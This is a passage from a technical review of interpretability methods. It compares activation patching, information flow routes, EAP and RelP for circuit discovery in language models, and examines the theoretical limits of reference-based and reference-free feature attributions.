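Heimersheim and Nanda also describe the limits of activation patching. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two politicians. It misses any component that only indicates that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing on both prompts. They write that activation patching is "always based on prompt distributions" and supports no conclusions about the model's behaviour on other prompts. They advise trying several kinds of second prompt.

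Some researchers avoid writing a second prompt by adding random noise to the model's numerical representation of the key words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with swapping names, using GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. When they measured effects by the probability of the right answer, swapping names let them find one of the three main heads that copy the answer and neither of the two that detect the repeated name. With noise, they found none of the copying heads and one of the two that detect the repeated name. Each reference therefore revealed a different part of the circuit that earlier work had found. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping names because they suspect that noise creates inputs unlike anything in the training data, and so disrupts the mechanism under study.

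The choice of reference may also have a smaller effect. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares four ways of constructing the second input for a model of protein sequences, and reports that the choice affected the size of the circuit more than the underlying mechanism. However, a circuit found with one pair of inputs can fail on another pair, even for the same task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes two circuits in GPT-2 for making a verb agree with its subject, one found with a pair of sentences about senators and the other with a pair about teachers and parents. On the teachers and parents pair, the circuit found with that pair shifted the probabilities by 0.07 in the right direction, while the senators circuit shifted them by 0.22 in the wrong direction. This is a single example chosen to be striking, so it shows that such reversals happen but not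 how often.

The two prompts usually have to match in form as well. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) notes that EAP and EAP-IG need each prompt to have a partner with the same number of tokens, because they swap activations position by position. Such a partner is easy to write for a sentence with two names, but much harder for an ordinary paragraph.

### Information flow routes

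Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, object to patching because people have to write the prompts, the results depend on what they write, and researchers can study only behaviours that fit a template. They add that later components can compensate for a patched one, which hides its effect.

Ferrando and Voita illustrate the dependence on templates with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. Earlier work had found a circuit for this task by changing the first year so that it ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that the heads in this circuit were about as important for the 01 prompt as for the original, since the model still has to find a larger number. The heads became less important only when the year ended in 00, and Ferrando and Voita conclude that patching is fragile.

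The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. Ferrando and Voita used their own method to measure the heads' importance on each prompt, whereas patching measures what happens when a head's activation on one prompt replaces its activation on the other. A head can be equally important on both prompts and still carry different information, such as "above 32" on one and "above 01" on the other. In that case, patching would correctly detect the head. The choice of template does affect the result, but in much the same way as the choice of reference year affected the climate maps.

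Ferrando and Voita's alternative, information flow routes, needs only one prompt and one forward pass:

1. Start with the model's final representation of the last token, from which it predicts the next one.
2. This representation is a sum of vectors, each from a component or an earlier representation. Calculate how much each vector contributes to the sum.
3. Keep the connections whose importance exceeds a threshold, and repeat the calculation for the representations they come from.

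If y is the sum and z one of the vectors in it, the calculation in step 2 is

proximity of z = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖)

importance of z = proximity of z / total proximity of all the vectors in the sum

where ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values of y's entries. For example, let z₁ = (4, 1) and z₂ = (−1, 2), so that y = (3, 3) and ‖y‖ = 6. Taking away z₁ leaves z₂, with a length of 3, so the proximity of z₁ is 3. Taking away z₂ leaves a length of 5, so its proximity is 1. The importances are 3/4 and 1/4.

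The formula includes a comparison with zero, although it contains no second prompt. Setting z to zero reduces the sum to y − z, so the proximity is how much shorter y becomes without z. This is again occlusion, with zero as the fill value and the length of an internal vector as the output. Information flow routes therefore have a hidden reference, as Grad-CAM does.

They also differ from patching in that their formula doesn't include the answer. A head that adds a long vector to the residual stream counts as important even if the vector has no effect on the choice between "Mary" and "John". On the indirect-object task, Ferrando and Voita recovered most of the heads in the known circuit, but also several others that were active on almost every prompt. To isolate the task-specific heads, they used counterfactual prompts, running the method on sentences with three different names and subtracting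 the results.

The method can be used much more widely than patching because it runs on any text. Ferrando and Voita applied it to Llama 2 with 1,000 ordinary sentences and found some heads that are important in general, such as those that attend to the previous token, and others that matter mainly for computer code or for languages other than English. The method is also faster, taking 5 seconds on 50 examples of the indirect-object task, compared with 8 minutes for an automated form of patching.

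A more recent method, ACC++, also traces a circuit for a single prompt in one forward pass. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes it as needing no patching or counterfactual inputs, but the method still selects components by applying a counterfactual criterion to the attention heads' decisions.

### A benchmark scored with counterfactual prompts

Comparing these methods by whether they find the same connections can mislead, so it is better to test how well each circuit performs. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits differed in their connections but worked almost equally well on one another's tokens. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were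 enough for at least 99 per cent of the performance.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, did this for the models GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are indirect object identification, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC collection. Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual partner. In the indirect-object task, for example, a third name replaces the second mention of the giver, as in the last row of the table of names above.

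To test a circuit, Mueller and colleagues leave its connections alone and replace everything else in the model with activations from the counterfactual prompt. They then measure m, the difference between the logits of the right answer and an alternative. The circuit's faithfulness is

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

where "nothing" is the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit behaves like the full model. Since the result depends on how many connections the circuit may contain, they test ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them. The circuit-model distance is the average gap between the faithfulness and 1:

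distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the connections| dk

Lower scores are better. The calculation interpolates linearly between the measured circuit sizes, so a method scores 0.75, about the same as random circuits, if its circuits recover nothing with half of the connections and everything with all of them.

| Task and model | Random | Information flow routes | EAP, average activations | EAP, counterfactual prompts | EAP-IG, counterfactual prompts |
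|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Indirect object, Gemma-2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
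| Science (easy), Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Science (hard), Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Information flow routes do far worse than EAP-IG and sometimes worse than chance. Their score of 0.83 on Llama-3.1 means that at some sizes the circuit either pushed the output in the wrong direction or overshot the full model by more than double. They scored 0.89 on a second, private set of test sentences.

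However, the test favours methods that use counterfactual prompts, because it also uses these prompts to replace whatever lies outside the circuit. Image benchmarks can favour matched references in the same way. Mueller and colleagues expected circuits found with counterfactual prompts to score best, partly because the search for them resembles the evaluation.

The two EAP columns give an idea of how large this advantage is, because they differ only in their reference. One uses the counterfactual prompt, and the other uses each component's average activation over the data. Over all eleven combinations of task and model in the benchmark, the mean distance is 0.08 with counterfactual prompts, 0.19 with average activations, and 0.61 for information flow routes. A mismatched reference therefore increases EAP's mean distance by about 0.11, a small part of the 0.53 gap between information flow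 routes and EAP with counterfactual prompts.

The rest of the gap may not be due to the lack of a second prompt. Even with average activations, EAP calculates the gradient of m, which specifies the right answer and an alternative, while information flow routes have no such target. Mueller and colleagues also had to adapt the method to their own way of dividing up a model. The scores show that this version of information flow routes isolates tasks poorly, but not that every method without a second prompt would do as badly.

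The need for matched prompts reduces coverage, as the science questions show. These questions vary so much in wording that Mueller and colleagues could not replace their content word for word, as they could with the colour questions, so the counterfactuals only reorder the answers or change the letters that label them. For the question of how a tiger gets its stripes, the right answer is "from its parents". Patching a component that represented this fact in the same way on both prompts would make no difference. The resulting circuit may therefore explain how the model picks a letter but leave out how it retrieves the fact about tigers.

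### One model with a known circuit

Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model, with six layers of four heads each, to perform the indirect-object task with a circuit they had specified in advance. Because they knew the circuit, they could directly check how a method ranked the connections. They scored the ranking with AUROC, as for the medical images, but with connections in place of pixels. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

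| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging between the component's two activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 |
| EAP, counterfactual prompts | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, averaging between the two prompts' inputs | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.44 |
| Activation patching of connections | 0.28 |

Information flow routes tie with the version of EAP-IG that had a large lead in the previous table. EAP also does slightly better with average activations than with counterfactual prompts. Both results fit the suspicion that part of EAP-IG's lead came from scoring circuits with counterfactual prompts.

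But evidence from one small model isn't conclusive. The random rankings average 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, a deviation larger than the difference between the two references for EAP. Activation patching of connections, which measures each effect exactly, does worse than chance here, although it had the best score for GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. The model also learned a circuit that people designed, and nobody knows whether circuits that form in ordinary training are equally easy to find. The test shows that a method without a second prompt can match one that uses it when the scoring doesn't involve such prompts, but this is no reason to expect the same in Llama-3.1.

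### Repeating a circuit search without the pairs

A more direct test is to run the same search with and without counterfactual prompts, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did for subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They point out that researchers often can't write prompt pairs for an interesting behaviour because they have no hypothesis about it yet.

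One of their two attribution methods was Integrated Gradients, applied to the activations of components. The other was relevance patching, or RelP, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had introduced as an improvement on attribution patching. It keeps the difference between the two activations but replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρₖ from layer-wise relevance propagation:

effect of k ≈ (aₖ − a′ₖ) × ρₖ

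To get ρₖ, RelP holds some of the model's nonlinear parts at their current values, including the attention weights and the scaling factors that normalise each layer. It then calculates a gradient through the rest. Where the model multiplies two signals together, RelP halves the gradient to avoid counting the product twice. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested how well this approximates activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The gains for attention heads were smaller. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left cases without known counterfactual prompts to future work.

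Arora and colleagues first searched with pairs such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". They used 300 pairs for each of four sentence patterns and tested the circuits on 40 more. The test replaces everything outside the circuit with its average activation, and a good circuit still prefers the right verb form. They reached two main conclusions:

- Circuits made of individual MLP neurons are about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the entries of the MLPs' output vectors, for the same performance.
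- RelP finds better circuits than Integrated Gradients in almost all settings. With about 200 neurons, its circuits perform almost perfectly.

For the second search, Arora and colleagues removed the counterfactual sentences and used a reference of zero for every neuron. Circuits of MLP neurons were still considerably smaller than the alternatives, and RelP still needed fewer neurons than Integrated Gradients. Both results also held when the test replaced activations with zero instead of the average. But they give the figure of 200 neurons only for the paired search, so it is unclear how much removing the pairs affected circuit size.

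The unpaired search also kept some of the information in the pairs. It still explained the difference between the logits of "are" and "is", so someone had to name the alternative answer. Greedy-AS is similar in that the user can name another class without supplying a second image.

### The zero in unpaired RelP

Without pairs, the formula for RelP becomes

attribution of k = aₖ × ρₖ

Multiplying by the value itself makes zero the implicit reference, as in gradient × input and LRP. Arora and colleagues call this a "zero baseline". The halving corrects for the fact that gradient × input gives twice the value of Integrated Gradients on a product such as x₁x₂.

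Whether zero is a sensible reference depends on the component. Heimersheim and Nanda see no special meaning in an activation of zero and slightly prefer the average. But zero is meaningful for an MLP neuron, because a neuron with an activation of zero adds nothing to the residual stream. The drawback of a zero reference is that a neuron with the same high activation on every prompt can receive a large attribution, whereas a counterfactual prompt would cancel it out. Ferrando and Voita had the same problem with heads that are always active.

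On Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, RelP had an average distance of 0.08 for Llama-3.1, level with EAP and much better than the 0.59 for information flow routes. But Arora and colleagues tested only the paired form of RelP there, so this result doesn't show how well RelP would do with zero as the reference.

Arora and colleagues did use the unpaired form to study how a chat version of Llama-3.1 answers questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. They looked for neurons that explained the sum of the five highest logits, so they needed no counterfactual prompt or alternative answer. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with high attributions, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for naming a capital.

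Arora and colleagues checked the groups by multiplying the neurons' activations by a constant and observing the answer. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top prediction. For instance, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron in the capital group switched the answer from the capital to the state. A search with a zero reference can therefore, without a second prompt, find neurons that control an answer. The check covers only the neurons they chose by hand, so it is little evidence about the other 234.

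## Which findings carry over to reference-free explainers

Arora and colleagues had to repeat their search without paired prompts to learn whether their conclusions about circuits depended on those prompts. Checking a mathematical result is quicker, because the result carries over to any reference-free explainer that satisfies the premises of its proof. If an explainer doesn't satisfy them, the proof doesn't show whether the result holds for it, and the explainer may still have the same fault for another reason.

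Two results about reference-based explainers have proofs short enough to check this way. One concerns what can be inferred from an attribution about the model's behaviour near the input, and the other concerns features that equal their reference value.

### Guessing how the output responds to a change

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital wants to know whether its network reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) mentions a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result. The paper proves that such conclusions can be no better than guesses.

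In their setting, the user considers one feature j and a neighbourhood of width δ on either side of its value xⱼ. There are two candidate descriptions of how the output behaves there, such as "rises with the feature" and "falls with the feature". The user sees only the attribution and must decide which description is right. Let p₀ be the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models that fit one description, and p₁ the same for the other. The theorem is

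p₀ + p₁ ≤ 1

Tossing a coin already achieves ½ + ½. The proof uses four premises:

- **Completeness.** The attributions sum to f(x) minus the average output over the references.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), then feature j gets the attribution it would get if fⱼ were the whole model.
- **A distant reference.** At least some reference values of feature j lie outside the neighbourhood.
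- **A flexible class of models.** The class includes models that follow either description near x and continue in straight lines elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks can do this.

Integrated Gradients satisfies the first two premises, and so does the common form of SHAP that treats features as independent.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near x but have the same attribution. Suppose two models predict a person's capital from a single investment, with straight lines between the values shown here.

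| Amount invested | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90,000 | 90,000 | 110,000 |
| 100,000 (the input) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 110,000 | 110,000 | 90,000 |

Investing a little more raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B. But with a reference of zero, completeness requires an attribution of 100,000 − 0 = 100,000 dollars for both models. Linearity extends the example to models with more features, because adding separate functions of other features leaves this attribution unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues adjust the slope of the line outside the neighbourhood to produce any attribution they like. They can therefore build two models that behave identically near x but receive very different attributions.

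The construction uses only models without interactions, so its result also applies to some methods that the theorem doesn't cover as stated. Occlusion isn't complete in general, but when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, it gives feature j exactly fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ), as Integrated Gradients does. Occlusion therefore can't distinguish models A and B either.

### What the gradient can do instead

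The gradient is +1 for model A and −1 for model B. It isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues also describe a task on which the gradient does better. The user must decide whether steps of up to δ change the output by more than tδ or by at most half that amount, where t is a chosen slope. They show that the gradient always gives the right answer if δ is small enough (Proposition 3.5), while complete and linear methods are no better than guessing (Proposition 3.6).

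Proposition 3.5 needs a further condition. It is stated with a single δ for the whole class of models, but its proof chooses δ separately for each model. In a rich class no single δ works, because for any δ some model is flat at x and rises steeply just before the step ends. Its gradient at x is zero, the same as for a constant model. A single δ does work if every model's slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, in which case any δ up to t/(2β) is small enough.

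The gradient keeps its advantage under this limit. For example, with an input of 1 and a reference of 0, the models f(z) = 0 and f(z) = t z(z − 1) both output zero at the input and at the reference, so a complete method gives zero for both. The gradient at the input is zero for the first model and t for the second. The second model's slope changes by only 2t per unit, so the gradient can separate the two models with a δ of ¼.

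Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make the same condition explicit in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start from a set of models the user considers possible. Seeing the prediction f(x) narrows this set, and seeing the explanation narrows it further. They call an explanation informative if this further narrowing rules out some pattern of predictions on a sample of other inputs.

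By this standard, gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, even with a limit on how steep the slope can be. One can bend any such function in a tiny region around x to give it whatever gradient one wants, without changing its predictions on the sample. Günther and colleagues show that adding tiny wiggles to a linear function is enough to make its gradient uninformative. Gradients become informative when slopes can't change quickly. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees that can be arbitrarily deep, but informative if their depth has a known limit. When explanations are uninformative, collecting them for any finite number of inputs doesn't help.

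So a negative result does apply to the gradient, but it follows from the model's flexibility and does not depend on using a reference. It also concerns predictions at other inputs, while Proposition 3.5 concerns a neighbourhood that may be as small as the model requires. In practice, both results mean that a gradient supports a conclusion about a step of a given size only if we also know something about how smooth the model is.

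The nearest input with a different predicted class is one kind of explanation that stays informative even for very flexible models, because every closer input must share the original class. When S contains all the features, the quantity ε(S) that Greedy-AS uses is the distance to this input. However, Greedy-AS relies on an attack that finds some input of another class, not necessarily the nearest. Günther and colleagues prove that an input not guaranteed to be the nearest is uninformative for the same flexible models. Hsieh and colleagues note that verification methods could give a guaranteed lower bound on the distance, but these methods are slow and their bounds are often loose.

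### How often the failure occurs

The guessing theorem concerns the worst case, and a user may never meet a model like B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at averages, starting with a very simple family of models:

f(x) = a xⁿ − x, with n ≥ 2 and a drawn from the standard normal distribution

At x = 1, the slope is na − 1. Let m be the average of xⁿ over the references, with m between ½ and 1. They show (Proposition 3.10) that any complete and linear method gives an attribution with the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time.

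For example, let n = 2, and let half the references be −0.87 and half 0.87, so that m is about ¾. The attribution is then a/4 − 1, which is positive only when a exceeds 4, whereas the slope is positive when a exceeds ½. The signs disagree when a is between ½ and 4, which happens 31 per cent of the time.

This result also requires the references to average zero, an unstated condition, because the proof drops their average from the formula. With a single reference at 0.9 and n = 2, m is 0.81 and meets the stated premise, but the signs disagree only when a lies between 0.5 and 0.526, about 1 per cent of the time. The rate is low because the change in output over a short distance nearly always has the same sign as the slope. The proposition shows that wrong signs can be common when references are far from the input, but it doesn't give a minimum error rate for all references.

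### Experiments on eight datasets

An experimental finding carries over to another explainer only if researchers repeat the experiment with that explainer, because an experiment has no premises to check. Bilodeau and colleagues included reference-free methods from the start. They used five tables of data (wine origins, credit approvals, chess positions, proteins and the age of abalone, a shellfish) and three image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10). For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test examples per network.

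They tested the methods on two tasks. In the recourse task, they moved one feature by up to 10 per cent of its range in each direction and recorded whether the output was higher on average after an increase than after a decrease. A method passed if larger attributions went with rising outputs. In the spurious-feature task, they recorded whether the output varied unusually strongly, and a method passed if the size of the attribution predicted this.

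SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on the tables, though in many cases they didn't. All five methods were close to guessing on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tables are simpler, which makes their gradients a better guide to larger changes. Results were similar when they varied the size of the change between 1 and 50 per cent of the range.

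Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME with added noise all failed the image tests even though the proof doesn't cover them, so falling outside the proof is not a reason to recommend a method. Each test changed a single pixel, and a gradient may predict such a small effect poorly in a network whose output changes slope abruptly in many places.

The recourse results on the tables partly reflect the test's rule for interpreting attributions. In the capital model, the second investment has an attribution of −20,000 dollars relative to the average investor because this person invested less than average. Investing more would still raise the prediction, so a rule that takes a negative attribution to mean "an increase would lower the output" gives the wrong answer, even though the model is linear. Dividing −20,000 by the difference of −2,000 would give the correct slope of 10.

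This may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a reference of zero, which was each feature's mean after standardisation, than with each feature's minimum. The explained input's features are rarely, if ever, below their minimum in the data, so in a nearly linear model the minimum gives attributions with the same sign as the slope. The mean gives the opposite sign for every feature that is below average. SHAP, which compares the input with the training data, has the same problem. The experiments therefore support the claim that people misread these attributions, but they don't measure how much a more careful reader could learn from them.

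For tasks like these, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly, by changing the features and recording the output. This requires a known limit on how fast the output can change, but no reference and no access to the model's internals. They calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect over 90 per cent of the models that react noticeably to ten pixels of a possible watermark, with no false alarms.

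Bilodeau and colleagues proved that satisfying both completeness and linearity prevents a method from identifying local behaviour, so the theorem does not count against methods that lack these properties. Sarpong and Commey overstate it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Integrated Gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity.

### The borderline case of gradient × input

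Gradient × input asks for no reference, but it can be complete. ReLU networks without biases satisfy f(αx) = α f(x) for α > 0, and differentiating this with respect to α, then setting α to 1, gives

Σ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x) = f(x) − f(0)

So on these networks the method is complete relative to zero. It is also linear, because the derivative of a sum of separate functions with respect to xⱼ involves only fⱼ. Both premises about the explainer hold, so one might expect the theorem to apply.

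The theorem doesn't apply to networks without biases, because they don't satisfy its premise about the models. With one positive feature, such a network can only compute f(z) = cz, a straight line from the origin, so it can't represent Model B, which rises and then falls. If it outputs 100,000 at an input of 100,000, its slope must be 1, so the attribution determines the slope exactly. The same is true of Integrated Gradients from zero, which equals gradient × input on these networks. Hesse and colleagues removed the biases to save computation, but this also removes the ambiguity that the theorem depends on.

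In networks with biases, the theorem doesn't apply because gradient × input isn't complete. A simpler argument works with or without biases. The user knows xᵢ, so unless it is zero, they can divide gradient × input by it to recover the gradient and any information it contains.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, explain why a method without a reference can't be complete for every model. If a model outputs 115,000 whatever the two investments are, both investments should get zero, because a sensible attribution gives zero to a feature that never affects the output. But attributions that divide up f(x) itself must sum to 115,000, so the two requirements conflict. Equal splitting reaches that sum by crediting irrelevant features, while FullGrad assigns the remainder to the biases. Networks without biases avoid the conflict because they can't represent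 any constant except zero.

The same paper also has a more favorable result for complete methods. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider methods that are complete relative to x′, ignore irrelevant features and treat sums of models consistently. If small changes to the model also cause only small changes to the attribution, the attribution equals the gradient times (x − x′) plus a remainder at most proportional to M, the model's greatest curvature. When the model is nearly linear, M is small and a user can recover the gradient from Integrated Gradients by dividing by (x − x′). The guessing theorem therefore matters most for models that bend sharply between the reference and the input. The gradient is also least informative about larger steps for these models.

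### Features that equal their reference value

Dividing by xᵢ fails when xᵢ is zero, and this is a case of a second theorem. Hsieh and colleagues consider every attribution of the form

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × K

where K can be any expression that depends on the model, the input and the reference. If xᵢ = x′ᵢ, the attribution is zero, however much the model relies on the feature. They call such an explanation biased towards the reference value.

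Suppose we compare the person in the capital model with someone who put the same 100,000 dollars into the first investment and nothing into the second. The reference is then (100,000, 0), and the model predicts 105,000 dollars for it.

| Explainer | First investment | Second investment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients from (100,000, 0) | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Gradient × input | 105,000 | 10,000 | 115,000 |
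| Gradient | 1.05 | 10 | not meaningful |

Integrated Gradients attributes zero to the first investment, although most of the predicted capital comes from it. Zero is correct if the question is why this person will be richer than the other, because their first investments are the same. It becomes a bias only if someone takes it to mean that the first investment doesn't matter.

This theorem assumes that the explanation contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, as it does in many methods that need no reference. Hsieh and colleagues list Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP as methods with this factor, using a reference of zero for LRP. Gradient × input isn't on their list but has the same form, with x′ = 0 and K = ∂f/∂xᵢ. If an investor put nothing into the second investment, gradient × input and LRP assign that investment a score of zero, even though it offers the best return. The plain gradient, which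 lacks the factor, assigns it 10.

Other methods also give zero to a feature that equals its reference value, even without the factor. Hsieh and colleagues prove this for Baseline Shapley, where switching a feature to its reference value changes nothing if the two values are equal. The same argument works for occlusion. The result also holds inside a language model, where attribution patching and RelP multiply by aₖ − a′ₖ, so a component with the same activation on both prompts gets zero. When RelP runs without a second prompt, it instead gives zero to components whose activation is zero. In Grad-CAM, a position where a channel's activation is zero receives nothing from that channel.

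Averaging over references weakens the effect but doesn't always remove it. If K is the same for every reference, the attribution is zero whenever xᵢ equals the average reference. In the capital model, for example, Expected Gradients gives the second investment zero attribution when an investor has exactly the average amount of 3,000 dollars in it. In a nonlinear model, K varies with the reference, and the attribution is no longer zero. For f(x) = x² at x = 0, with references of −1 and 1, Expected Gradients gives −1 even though the input equals the average reference. Hsieh and colleagues expect that values close to the typical references will still tend to get low attributions.

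Conversely, SIGMA uses a reference, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because its formula lacks the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Sorting methods by whether they use a reference would therefore give the wrong answer about whether the theorem applies to SIGMA or to gradient × input.

The plain gradient can also miss features, in its case because of saturation. Whether this is more harmful than missing features that equal their reference depends on the data and the model.

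### Noise level and kernel width

Experiments with Integrated Gradients and similar methods often show that the explanation changes with the reference. SmoothGrad and LIME with added noise have no reference to vary, so this finding can't apply to them literally. But both require the user to choose how far from the input to sample, and that choice can also change the explanation.

SmoothGrad's ranking of features can change with its noise level σ. For f(x₁, x₂) = 0.1 sin(20x₁) + x₂, the plain gradient at (0, 0) is (2, 1), so x₁ ranks first. SmoothGrad gives x₁ the value 2e^(−200σ²) and leaves x₂ at 1. At σ = 0.05, the value for x₁ is 1.21, so x₁ still ranks first. At σ = 0.1, it falls to 0.27 and x₂ ranks first, because the wider noise averages out more of the rapid oscillation in x₁.

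Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, analyse this effect for a variant of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them. They treat the model as a mixture of waves of different frequencies ω. Taking a gradient amplifies the fast waves, and adding noise suppresses them. Together, the two operations weight each frequency by

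ω² × e^(−8π²σ²ω²)

This weight peaks at a frequency of about 0.11/σ and is small for very low and very high frequencies, so doubling the noise level σ halves the frequency that contributes most to the explanation. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the method can give contradictory explanations when the noise level changes, and they show photographs for which the maps from a ResNet-50 differ visibly between noise levels.

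Their framework also connects this problem to the choice of reference. In it, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and the averaging step of Integrated Gradients differ only in the points at which they take gradients. Choosing a noise level or a reference therefore means choosing where to take gradients. So that users don't have to choose a noise level, Mehrpanah and colleagues either select the σ whose weighting best matches the frequencies in the model or combine the maps from several levels. As with UNI's automated reference, though, the selected σ may not suit the user's question.

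LIME's kernel width determines how quickly the weight of an altered copy falls with its distance from the input. *Regional Explanations* (2026) trained a random forest on 80 per cent of the German credit data, a standard table of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, and computed LIME coefficients for the remaining applicants with two slightly different widths. Some coefficients differed greatly between the two widths.

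LIME's default width does little to guard against a poor choice. It is ¾√n for n features, or about 3.4 for the credit data. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) argues that a width above 1 isn't truly local, and the default exceeds 1 with two or more features. *Green LIME* (2025) calls it difficult, if not impossible, to specify a reasonable width when the shape of the model is unclear. Users of Integrated Gradients have much the same problem choosing a reference when their data have no natural one.

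Tuning the width can't correct every error. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), LIME's error was about 1.2 to 1.6 times that of two rival linear methods at every width tested, on all four datasets. More sampling didn't close the gap, since the rivals were more accurate with 100 samples than LIME was with 100,000. Reference-free sampling methods can therefore differ in accuracy for reasons unrelated to the neighbourhood, just as two methods with the same reference can disagree.

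A width is still easier to examine than a reference. It is a single number, so a user can plot the explanation against it, whereas a reference for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. For a smooth model, the explanation also approaches the gradient as the width of the noise shrinks, while references have no such limit. For a random forest like the one in the credit experiment, however, the limit is almost always zero, so the user has to choose a nonzero width.

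### Limits that apply to every explainer

Some findings carry over automatically because their premises concern only the data or the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. "Complete" here describes the ranking, not attributions that sum to a difference. The proof needs only the Rashomon property, which holds when equally good models disagree about which features matter. If two investments always rise and fall together, one model may rely on the first and another on the second. A faithful ranking must then differ between the two models, whether it comes from SHAP or from a plain gradient.

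The table sets out how far each finding extends.

| Finding | Premise used | Explainers reached | Explainers not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions can be no better than guesses about behaviour near x | completeness and linearity, a distant reference, flexible models | Integrated Gradients, SHAP, Baseline Shapley, Expected Gradients; occlusion by the same construction | gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME with added noise, gradient × input |
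| All five methods tested were near guessing on images | none, measured directly | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME | untested methods |
| A feature equal to its reference gets zero | a factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, or a swap between the two values | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Baseline Shapley, occlusion; LRP and gradient × input at zero | gradient, SmoothGrad, SIGMA |
| Dividing up f(x) credits irrelevant features | attributions that sum to f(x), models that include constants | equal splitting | gradient; gradient × input on networks without biases |
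| The explanation changes with a setting | a reference, noise level or kernel width | Integrated Gradients, SHAP, SmoothGrad, LIME | gradient |
| The explanation rules out no predictions at other inputs | very flexible models | gradient on differentiable functions, SHAP on deep trees | the exact nearest input of another class |
| No ranking is faithful, stable and complete | equally good models that disagree about the features | every method that ranks features | none |

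## What a fair comparison would require

Researchers usually choose between a reference-based explainer and a reference-free one by running the same test on both. The most common tests remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's output falls. But the values that replace these features are themselves a reference, and the choice of values can determine which explainer scores better.

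### Deletion and insertion scores

The deletion and insertion tests in the earlier comparisons both average the output over a series of steps. For an explanation that ranks n features, the scores are

deletion = (1/n) × Σₖ f(x with the top k features replaced)

and

insertion = (1/n) × Σₖ f(x with all except the top k features replaced)

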